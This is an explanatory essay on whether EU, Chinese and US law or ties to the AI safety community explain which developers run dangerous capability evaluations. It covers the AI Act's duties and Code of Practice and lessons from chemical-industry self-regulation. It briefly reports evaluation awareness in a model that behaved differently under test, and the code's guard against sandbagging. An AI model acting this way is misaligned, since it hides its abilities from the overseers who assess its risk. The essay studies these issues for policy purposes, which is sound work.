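# Does regulation explain which AI developers test for catastrophic risks?

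## What is being compared: tests, laws and ties to the safety community

Some developers of advanced AI check before releasing a new model whether it could help a user build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they publish what they find. Others publish little or nothing. One explanation for the difference is law. The European Union, China and several American states now regulate AI models, and a developer that ignores the rules risks fines or the loss of a market. A competing explanation is a developer's ties to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits, funders and evaluators who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. Knowing whether earlier laws led to testing would help governments judge whether a new law is likely to do the same.

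On a first reading, the public record of 2026 fits the legal explanation badly. Meta, an American company, had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that developers can use to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Yet in April 2026 it published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, more than 150 pages on a new model, with results on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Mistral, a Paris company, had signed the code. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine developers by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found no mention of any such test for Mistral Large 3, which Mistral (2025) had introduced as its most capable model. The European Open Source AI Index found no paper or preprint on the model either.

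Several things could explain this contrast even if European law works as intended. Mistral may have run tests without publishing the results, or the strictest part of the EU's rules may not have covered Large 3. The two models also differed in strength relative to their rivals.

### What the tests measure

Frontier risk testing means testing whether an advanced model could cause or enable large-scale harm, mainly through biological, chemical or cyber attacks or loss of human control. A dangerous capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, that measures one ability that could lead to such harm.

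Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, a biological test in which a model must work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Evaluators care about troubleshooting because much laboratory skill is tacit, so a novice can find a published protocol but may not know why it fails. Meta compared Muse Spark's score of 49.7 percent with 49.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other tests compare models with people. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 people with doctorates. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent.

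Meta's evaluators concluded from the virology test and others like it that they could not rule out the model contributing materially to a chemical or biological attack. They rated it "high risk" before safeguards, which under Meta's own rules blocked release until safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and released Muse Spark inside its own assistant, Meta AI. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Mistral lets anyone download its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Users can then modify a model without the developer's oversight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report*. If such a model tests badly, its developer has fewer options short of withholding it.

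The cyber example is Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Meta gave its model, Muse Spark, a Linux machine and let it run commands and install tools. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden string of text that proves the attack succeeded. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of the exercises on a single attempt, compared with 93 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set. Based partly on this evidence, Meta judged that Muse Spark was well short of automating the attacks Meta worries about, and rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower" from the start.

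Developers can also use a score like this to advertise a model. When Mistral previewed Large 4, the successor to Large 3, in October 2026, it told security teams that the model solves 93 percent of Cybench as a reason to adopt it. On another cyber benchmark, CyberGym, Muse Spark scored 43.5 percent and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 43.2. The Future of Life Institute counted Muse Spark's result as part of a risk assessment but excluded GLM-5's, because Z.ai had reported it only as a measure of skill. The distinction is fair, because a benchmark becomes a dangerous capability evaluation when someone asks what harm the measured ability would permit, though it depends as much on what a developer writes about a score as on the score itself.

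Meta linked scores to decisions through a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In a sample framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the developer compares test results with risk tiers and checks that its safeguards are adequate for the measured level before going ahead with development, release or use. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Of the nine developers in the institute's review, the five American ones have a framework, while Mistral and the three Chinese developers have none. Few frameworks set numerical thresholds, so developers still rely heavily on their own judgment when deciding how to act on a score.

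### Legal exposure and home jurisdiction

A developer's legal exposure is the penalties and loss of market access it risks under the laws of every place where it operates or sells. Its home jurisdiction, the country or bloc where it is based, accounts for only part of that exposure. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, but it sells access to its Claude models in Europe, and the AI Act applies to those sales as it would to a Paris company's.

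The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk", and presumes a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the law, gives three examples, all from American companies: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its legal page, Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" without mentioning systemic risk. A regulator might disagree with that label, but if it is right, the EU's duty to assess severe risks never applied to Large 3, and the American companies had more exposure to that part of European law for their leading models than Mistral did. Meta's refusal to sign the code did not change its duties under the Act, since the code is only one way to show compliance.

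This weakens an inference that the Future of Life Institute invites when it remarks on the "European dissonance" between strong regulation and a European developer, Mistral, in last place. The remark compares Mistral's record with its home jurisdiction. A test of whether law works would compare what each developer did with the duties that applied to its model.

Developers are also exposed to government action under laws that are not about AI testing. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A developer deciding how much to test may consider the risk of such an intervention as well as the risk of a fine.

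### Community ties, and why they are hard to isolate

Community ties are a developer's links to the safety community through founders, staff, funders, outside evaluators and shared research. Nobody keeps a register of these ties, so a researcher has to rely on visible signs, such as founders' careers. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Nolan. That links the company to other developers rather than to organizations that work on severe risks. For staff, the signs are the safety teams a company names and where their members worked before. For funders, the sign is early money from people or foundations whose main cause is AI risk. Outside evaluators appear in test reports. For example, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examined both GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark.

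These signs are not equally useful. A company has its founders and first investors before it decides anything about testing, but an outside evaluator usually arrives afterwards. A developer that began testing because a law required it may well then hire an evaluator, and that tie would be a result of the testing rather than its cause. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees is also an ambiguous sign of commitment, and the Future of Life Institute now asks developers about such financial links.

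Even good measures of exposure and ties would not make up for the small sample. Only one of the institute's nine developers, Mistral, is European, so any practice peculiar to Mistral will look like an effect of being in Europe.

Differences in capability make the comparison even harder to interpret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the longest records of safety research and of support for outside researchers, but they also build some of the most capable models. Developers have more reason to test a capable model because it has more dangerous abilities to find. Such a model also brings in revenue that can pay for evaluators, and it raises legal exposure, since the EU's threshold depends on the computation used in training. Capability is therefore a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates or inflates the association between them.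 Mistral's models have generally trailed the top American systems, so lower capability could explain the missing tests for Large 3 about as well as weak ties could.

The same difficulty applies to Meta. Around the time of Muse Spark, the company had reshuffled its AI leadership, and legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and America. By Meta's own measurements, the model was also competitive with its best rivals on most of the safety report's metrics. Any of these could explain why the report was long.

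### Promising, running, publishing and acting

A developer's "testing" can mean promising tests, running them, publishing the results or acting on them. Each can happen without the others, and a law or a tie to the safety community might affect only one of them.

Signing a code or publishing a safety framework is a promise, and a company's practice on a particular model can fall short of it. Anthropic says its general process includes human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. The company ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, but the Future of Life Institute found none for its successor, Opus 4.7.

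Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has run a test. Before releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral announced that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities were probing a version with looser restrictions. The announcement is evidence of testing, but not of what the testers found. A test can also give an unreliable result. Apollo Research found a higher rate of "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, in Muse Spark than in any other model it had seen. Meta then found signs of changed behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider the problem general and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

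Most comparisons of AI developers measure what the developers publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its reliance on public sources makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It sent the nine developers a questionnaire to fill the gaps, and five replied; Mistral did not. "Not mentioned" in its tables therefore means that a developer has published nothing about a test, and readers can't tell from the tables whether the developer ran one.

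The outcome that matters most for safety is whether developers act on their test results. Meta's safeguards are one example of such action. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the institute's review found published evaluations but no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Timing also matters. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad use inside the company, so outsiders had not finished checking for dangers before that use began.

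### What the evidence can establish

Theory can predict how a developer should respond to a penalty or to pressure from its staff, but it cannot show whether any developer responded that way. Legal texts show which tests the law requires, from whom and from what date. If no law requires a test, a legal duty cannot have directly caused a developer to run it, although the expectation of a future law might have.

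Comparing developers at one moment can show whether testing correlates with legal exposure or with ties to the safety community. With so few companies, though, it will be hard to separate either factor from how capable each developer's models are. Following the same developers over time helps, because a company's founders and original investors stay the same while the law changes. A jump in testing just before a legal deadline would suggest that the law increased testing, unless the developer also released a much stronger model in the same months.

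People from the safety community may have designed the tests that legislators later wrote into law. If so, a developer with no ties to it could run the community's tests because the law required it. That developer's testing would then depend on both the law and the community, and no comparison between companies could separate their effects.

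## Why legal exposure might change testing, and why it might not

The most direct way a law can change testing is through deterrence. A developer that cares only about money will test a model if testing costs less than the expected penalty for not testing, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If testing costs C and the fine is F, the developer will test when that probability exceeds C/F.

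Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can face a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The other figures here are illustrative. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of €600 million. If a year of frontier risk testing costs it €12 million, testing pays when the probability of being caught and fined for skipping it is above the break-even point of 2 percent.

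In practice the deterrent is probably weaker than this. Three percent is the maximum fine, and if the regulator usually imposes a tenth of it, the break-even probability rises to 20 percent. Testing can also cost more than the evaluators' wages, because a bad result may delay a launch. A 10 percent chance of a delay that costs €180 million raises the expected cost of testing from €12 million to €30 million. Testing would then save money only if the chance of a fine were above 5 percent for the full fine, or 50 percent for the smaller one.

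Small developers have less financial incentive to test, since the cost of building a good biological test does not shrink with revenue. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, a fine of 3 percent is €6 million. That is less than the tests cost, so skipping them would save money even if a fine were certain. The AI Act partly corrects for this with an alternative ceiling of €15 million, but testing would still be the less expensive choice only if the probability of a fine were above 80 percent.

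Detection also depends on what a developer fails to do. A regulator can easily see that a required report is missing, but to notice that the developer ran a test badly, it needs people who know how to run one well.

Deterrence therefore predicts that testing will increase most at large developers, that the increase will start when the regulator gains the power to fine, and that the tests will cover little beyond what the law specifies. It does not predict that developers will publish more. If a law requires reports only to the regulator, a developer can comply fully without publishing anything new.

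### Selling in Europe and testing for everywhere

A developer that breaks European law may also lose its European customers, which can cost more than a fine. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how this threat spreads European rules abroad. Companies adapt their products to sell in Europe, then often find it simplest to sell the same products everywhere.

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for a regulator's standards to spread to other markets. The regulator's own market has to be too valuable for companies to give up. American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, hardly reacted to EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals, while Korean and Japanese makers with many European customers adapted. The regulator needs the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules, and also the political will to make them stricter than other countries'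 rules. It must regulate something that cannot move away, which is usually true of consumers but not of capital. Finally, companies' production must be "non-divisible", meaning that keeping different standards for different markets is impossible or not worth the expense.

Bradford gives examples of several kinds of non-divisibility. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google had technical trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its global operations. Dow Chemicals could have made separate products for Europe, but it brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals law because a single process was cheaper. By contrast, film distributors divide their markets easily with region codes on DVDs,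 and a company can pay European wages only in Europe.

Most of these conditions seem to hold for AI testing. A developer cannot escape the Act by moving a laboratory out of Europe, because the Act also covers foreign providers that sell there, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of these models, has to assess tests that few people outside the developers and specialist evaluators know how to run.

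In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's theory to a draft of the AI Act. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in Europe, and then whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere or maintain a second version. The second decision depends largely on how early in development the two versions would have to diverge, a problem they call "early forking". Tesla, for example, reduced the functions of its Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. With a rule about training data, a developer might have to train a second model to keep a non-compliant version, so it would have a good reason to sell the compliant one everywhere.

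Siegmann and Anderljung also expected companies to apply new risk management systems worldwide, since most of the cost might be in setting them up. They cite a study for the Commission that estimated a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year afterwards. This was a forecast, made when the Commission's draft did not yet contain specific duties for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought there might still be a Brussels effect for such models, because customers would want to build compliant products on them.

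Testing is an even clearer case of non-divisibility than most of these examples. A manufacturer that replaces a toxic ingredient worldwide pays for the substitute in every batch. A developer that tests a model's dangerous capabilities for Europe can use the results in every other market at no extra cost, as long as it offers the same weights there.

A developer can more easily treat Europe separately when deciding what to do with the result. It can add a filter for European users only, which is a late fork like Tesla's. It can send the results to the AI Office and publish nothing. It can also release the model in America first and test it months later, before the European launch. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that a company that found a risk through its European procedures might feel compelled to fix it everywhere, especially if American courts would hold it accountable for what it had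 learned. They added, more speculatively, that some companies might keep their European products separate to avoid this. A developer that sells the same weights everywhere could hardly argue that a danger it found in Europe was absent elsewhere.

This reasoning does not apply to developers that build a separate model for one market. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that Chinese rules would spread through markets in the same way as European ones, partly because companies often already make products specifically for China.

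If testing is non-divisible, comparisons between developers become harder to interpret. Suppose eight developers all sell in Europe, two of them are based there, and European law leads all eight to run the same five tests. Their scores would not differ, so home jurisdiction would explain none of the variance, even though the law had produced every test. A lack of variation among companies that sell in Europe is therefore no evidence that European law is weak. To see the law's effect, a researcher would have to compare these companies with developers that do not sell there, or with their own behavior before the law.

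The same reasoning limits what a researcher can infer from community ties. Even if ties account for all the remaining differences among these eight developers, the law may still explain why all of them test at least a little.

Companies can also avoid European law by leaving Europe. Bradford thinks they rarely will, because Europe has so many affluent consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a milder response, where a company develops a product for other markets first and takes on the European compliance costs later, if at all. They expected large companies with established compliance departments to stay and smaller ones to cut back. A developer can hold back one model from Europe and keep selling others there, so evidence of avoidance would be a poorly tested model that is on sale elsewhere but late or absent in Europe.

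### Acting before a law applies

Developers may also respond to a law before its deadline. Building a biological test and hiring people who can interpret it takes time, so a developer that expects a duty to test next summer must start well before then. It may also prefer to test a new model properly at release if the model will still be on sale when the duty begins. Early compliance would produce a gradual rise in testing before the deadline and little change on the day itself. More capable models could produce the same gradual rise. Looking at developers that the law will not cover could help separate the two explanations, because they have no reason to comply early but still have a reason to test a more capable model.

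An industry may instead regulate itself in the hope that legislators will leave it alone. Nash examined the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The best-known code is Responsible Care, which the chemical industry's American trade association created in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Basta reports the argument that the program began as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation". If AI developers have the same motive, they should make more promises while a bill is pending, and those promises should weaken if it fails.

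Researchers have studied Responsible Care closely to see whether such promises change what companies do. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to verify the results, and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used factories' compulsory reports of toxic emissions to test whether members of Responsible Care became cleaner. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

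Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the program. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of about 0.4. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, but that test is weak because it can detect an effect only through the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox found no evidence that the program helped its members improve, though they were cautious about saying that it slowed them down.

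The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have affected outsiders more than members, perhaps because it drew attention to the firms that had stayed out.

King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear power industry, where a self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is widely thought to have reduced the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who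 know enough to judge it. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In a later account on the Tuck School of Business website, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the program.

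The lesson from Responsible Care applies most directly to safety frameworks, because developers choose their own thresholds and largely judge their own results, as the chemical firms did with their targets. It applies less well to the EU's Code of Practice, because the AI Office can act against a signatory that breaches the underlying law, which makes the code more like the nuclear case. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than chemical firms, and small groups generally find it easier to cooperate. Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI today, because it relied on compulsory emissions data from both members and non-members, while most evidence about AI testing comes from what developers choose to publish.

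Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes companies keep such promises. They examined whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 went on to comply better if they had committed to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

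For AI, this suggests that a signature on the Code of Practice will mean more if the AI Office inspects signatories closely, and probably less if the developer signed under pressure or had tested little before. The parallel is imperfect because air-quality inspectors apply a settled standard, while AI developers and evaluators have not agreed on how much testing is enough for a new model. Even close inspection might therefore fail to distinguish a real commitment from an empty one.

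### Complying on paper

A developer can also satisfy the wording of a law with very little real testing. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found similar behavior among companies in China certified to International Organization for Standardization standards. The companies chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, their customers' preferences and monitoring, and the sanctions they expected, so a certificate alone was weak evidence of a company's practice.

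*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the problems that arise when companies regulate themselves as a group. In adverse selection, poor performers join to hide among better ones. In moral hazard, members shirk because nobody can see how hard they work. In free riding, companies that contribute nothing enjoy the industry's improved reputation. King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike to outsiders.

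AI testing leaves plenty of room for moral hazard because a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out its abilities. A developer that wants a low score on a cyber test can allow the model only one attempt and withhold tools that a real attacker would use. Unless the developer's report describes the method in detail, it will look much like a report from a developer that spent weeks on the same test.

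If many developers comply only on paper, a deadline will bring more documents but not deeper tests. Developers that sign a code will publish more than those that refuse, but they will be no more likely to run trials with human participants, hire outside evaluators or delay a release. A review that counts whether a developer reports any biological test would treat this as a success for the law.

### Skills and norms from the safety community

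The rival account starts from this weakness. A law can require developers to assess the risk of biological attack, but someone then has to know which laboratory skills matter, write questions that a search engine cannot answer, and judge whether the score is worrying. Few people can do this, and many of them belong to the AI safety community. A developer without them will struggle to design an informative test, even if it can still produce a document.

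On this account, the safety community also helps with enforcement. A regulator needs the same experts, as employees or advisers, to judge whether a test was any good. Evaluators who examine several developers' models can notice when one report is thin, and employees who care about severe risks can object inside the company or alert the authorities. The safety community thus supplies King and Lenox's informed outsiders, as well as some informed insiders. These people make a penalty for bad testing more likely, so the deterrent effect of a fine depends partly on them.

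Norms matter most for testing that the law doesn't require. Fear of a fine gives a developer no reason to exceed the legal minimum, but staff who regard testing as part of building a model properly will test for dangers the law doesn't cover, and will do it before any deadline. They may also insist that the company act on the results.

If these arguments are right, law and community ties multiply each other's effects. A strict duty would change little at a developer with no ties, and much more at one that already employs people who can carry it out. Which of the two matters more would therefore vary by developer, because the effect of each depends on how much there is of the other.

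There are good reasons to doubt the strong version. Once a law creates demand for evaluations, a developer without ties can hire staff or pay an outside firm, and it can copy much of the method from published tests. A lack of skills would then delay the law's effect by a year or two, but not block it. Responsible Care is also evidence against relying on norms. Its designers hoped that shared values, peer pressure and the exchange of good practice would change members' behavior, but King and Lenox found no sign that they did.

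That evidence is weaker than it looks because the norms came from a trade association. King and Lenox point out that such a body can protect its members by improving the industry's image without solving the underlying problem. People who joined an AI company because they fear a catastrophe have less reason to be satisfied with a better image. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and they may lose influence when a test threatens an important launch.

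### What each account predicts

Developers that refused to sign a voluntary code are especially useful for telling these accounts apart. The law binds them as much as it binds signers, so deterrence and market access both predict that they will test if they sell in Europe. The community account predicts that they will test well only if they have strong ties. Deadlines help to separate real compliance from compliance only on paper, if researchers measure the depth of tests as well as their number. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, even within the same company. In the table, "signers" are developers that accepted a voluntary code such as the EU's. The predictions are about tests that developers run, except where the table mentions promises or documents.

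| Account | Signers | Refusers | Strict and light jurisdictions | Around deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Run the tests the law requires | Run the same tests, since they face the same duties | More testing where legal exposure is higher, especially at large developers | Jump when fines become possible |
| Market access | Test every model they sell in Europe | Do the same if they sell in Europe | Little difference by home jurisdiction among sellers in Europe; less testing among other developers | Rise by the time the duty applies to sales |
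| Early compliance | Start before the duty applies | Start early too if they expect enforcement | Early rise only among developers that a coming law will reach | Gradual rise beforehand, little change on the day |
| Forestalling law | Make many promises; test unevenly | Make separate promises or free ride | Most promises where a law is likely but has not passed | Promises grow while a bill is pending and weaken if it fails |
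| Leaving the market | Stay and test | Delay or withhold some models | Poorly tested models on sale only in light jurisdictions | Withdrawals and late launches near the date |
| Paper compliance | Produce more documents than refusers, but no deeper tests | Produce fewer documents; test to a similar depth | More documents in strict jurisdictions; similar depth everywhere | Jump in documents, no change in depth |
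| Community ties | Test in depth only if ties are strong | Test in depth if ties are strong | Differences follow ties more than location | Deeper testing mainly at developers with strong ties; other changes follow staff and evaluators |

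## What European Union law requires, and who accepted its code

The theories above make different predictions about developers that sign a voluntary code and developers that refuse, and about what happens near legal deadlines. To check these predictions, a researcher has to know what European law requires, who must comply and since when. The AI Act states the duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice describes one way of meeting them in much more detail.

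### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), such a provider must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. None of these duties involves a dangerous capability evaluation, so a developer whose models are subject to only these duties can comply with the Act without running one.

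Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The article doesn't name any particular test or weapon.

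Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the Act's documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

The law uses training computation as a rough proxy for capability when sorting models into tiers. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word fragment from which the model learns. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which lowers the total, so a very large model can stay below the threshold. Developers rarely publish the number of tokens, so outsiders often have to guess which tier a model belongs to.

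A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can put a model in the upper tier even if its training used less computation. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought that the threshold would soon cover too many models, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to narrow the group, for example by raising the threshold or by looking at capabilities directly. Such a change could free a developer with mid-ranking models, such as Mistral, from any European duty to test for catastrophic risks,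 while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would remain under it.

As 高 (2026) points out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, these duties bind any provider that supplies the European market. But the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no assets in Europe.

### From safety framework to model report

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

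A developer that follows the chapter starts by writing a safety framework. For each main risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that describes dangerous capabilities the model does not yet have. The developer also states which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale.

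Next, the developer identifies the risks. It has to draw up its own list, but four risks always belong on it:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

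Manipulation goes beyond the usual scope of frontier risk testing. The other three are its core subjects.

Measure 3.2 of the chapter then requires model evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art". It gives examples, such as question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, but lets the developer choose. It does not mention the Virology Capabilities Test or Cybench. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators might find abilities they had not thought to look for. The glossary defines "state of the art" as research and technology beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. The legal standard should therefore rise as leading developers and outside researchers improve their methods, without any change to the text.

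Appendix 3 explains how to run the tests. Much of it concerns elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Evaluators have to match the skills of the attackers they are worried about, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. They also have to guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. The appendix suggests a doctorate or three years' relevant work as a sign of expertise, and says that giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

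These rules address the moral hazard described earlier. A developer that made little effort to bring out a model's abilities would break the code even if it reported the score honestly. But the AI Office would notice the breach only if it examined how the developer had run the test.

Besides running its own evaluations, a developer must bring in qualified outside evaluators for each risk, and they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. Under one of the chapter's two exceptions, a developer can go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

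The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin, on light tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause harm. The earlier model can be one that went on sale before July 2025, even if it never went through the full process, as long as the developer has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception saves developers from repeating expensive tests on every smaller or cheaper version, but it also means the code does not guarantee an outside evaluation for each new release.

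The developer uses the results to decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for errors in the tests. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back. The developer makes this decision itself because the AI Office does not approve models before they go on sale.

The developer justifies the decision in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the day the model goes on sale. The report has to include all relevant evaluation results and explain how evaluators ran and scored each test and how they brought out the model's abilities. It also has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help the Office interpret the scores itself. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first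 and the full one within 15 business days. A developer generally has to send an update every six months for its most capable models.

### What outsiders can see

Very little of this material has to become public. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

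| Material | What the AI Office receives | What the code requires the developer to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of its adoption | A summary, if necessary; nothing if all the developer's models count as similarly safe or safer |
| Evaluation results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | A high-level description, if necessary; nothing for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer |
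| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available reports, within the limits of confidentiality agreements | Nothing, though evaluators may publish their own findings |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

The code gives outside researchers a limited right to publish. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could become the best public source on how dangerous a model is, but their findings would not show what the developer itself had tested before release.

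A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 generally forbids the European Commission to publish business secrets that it obtains in proceedings against a provider. The Commission can publish them if a stronger interest justifies disclosure, but the provider has a chance to object first. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the regulation.

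If a signatory publishes no biological test results for a new model, there are four possible explanations. The model may fall into the Act's lower tier, or it may count as similarly safe. The developer may have tested it thoroughly and decided that a public summary was unnecessary, or it may have run no test and broken the law. The AI Office can find out which is true, but a reader of the developer's website can't. Any of the four could explain why Mistral has published no such results for Large 3.

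Comparisons based on published results will tend to understate any effect the Act has had, because the law requires much more testing than disclosure. They can also overstate it. For example, European law probably does not explain the length of Meta's report on Muse Spark, because a high-level summary would have satisfied the code.

### Who signed, and for what reasons

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's list of signatories includes no Chinese developer.

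The list has changed since, though not among the large companies. In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 organizations that had signed in full. By September, eight small ones were no longer on it and one newcomer, AI Studio Delta, had joined, leaving 21. Several of the remaining signatories, such as the business software company ServiceNow, are not known for building frontier models, so their promise to follow the safety chapter has few practical consequences.

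The Commission argues that companies should sign the code because following it will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in some other way. In guidelines from July 2025, it added that companies that don't follow the code could expect more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office would know less about what they were doing.

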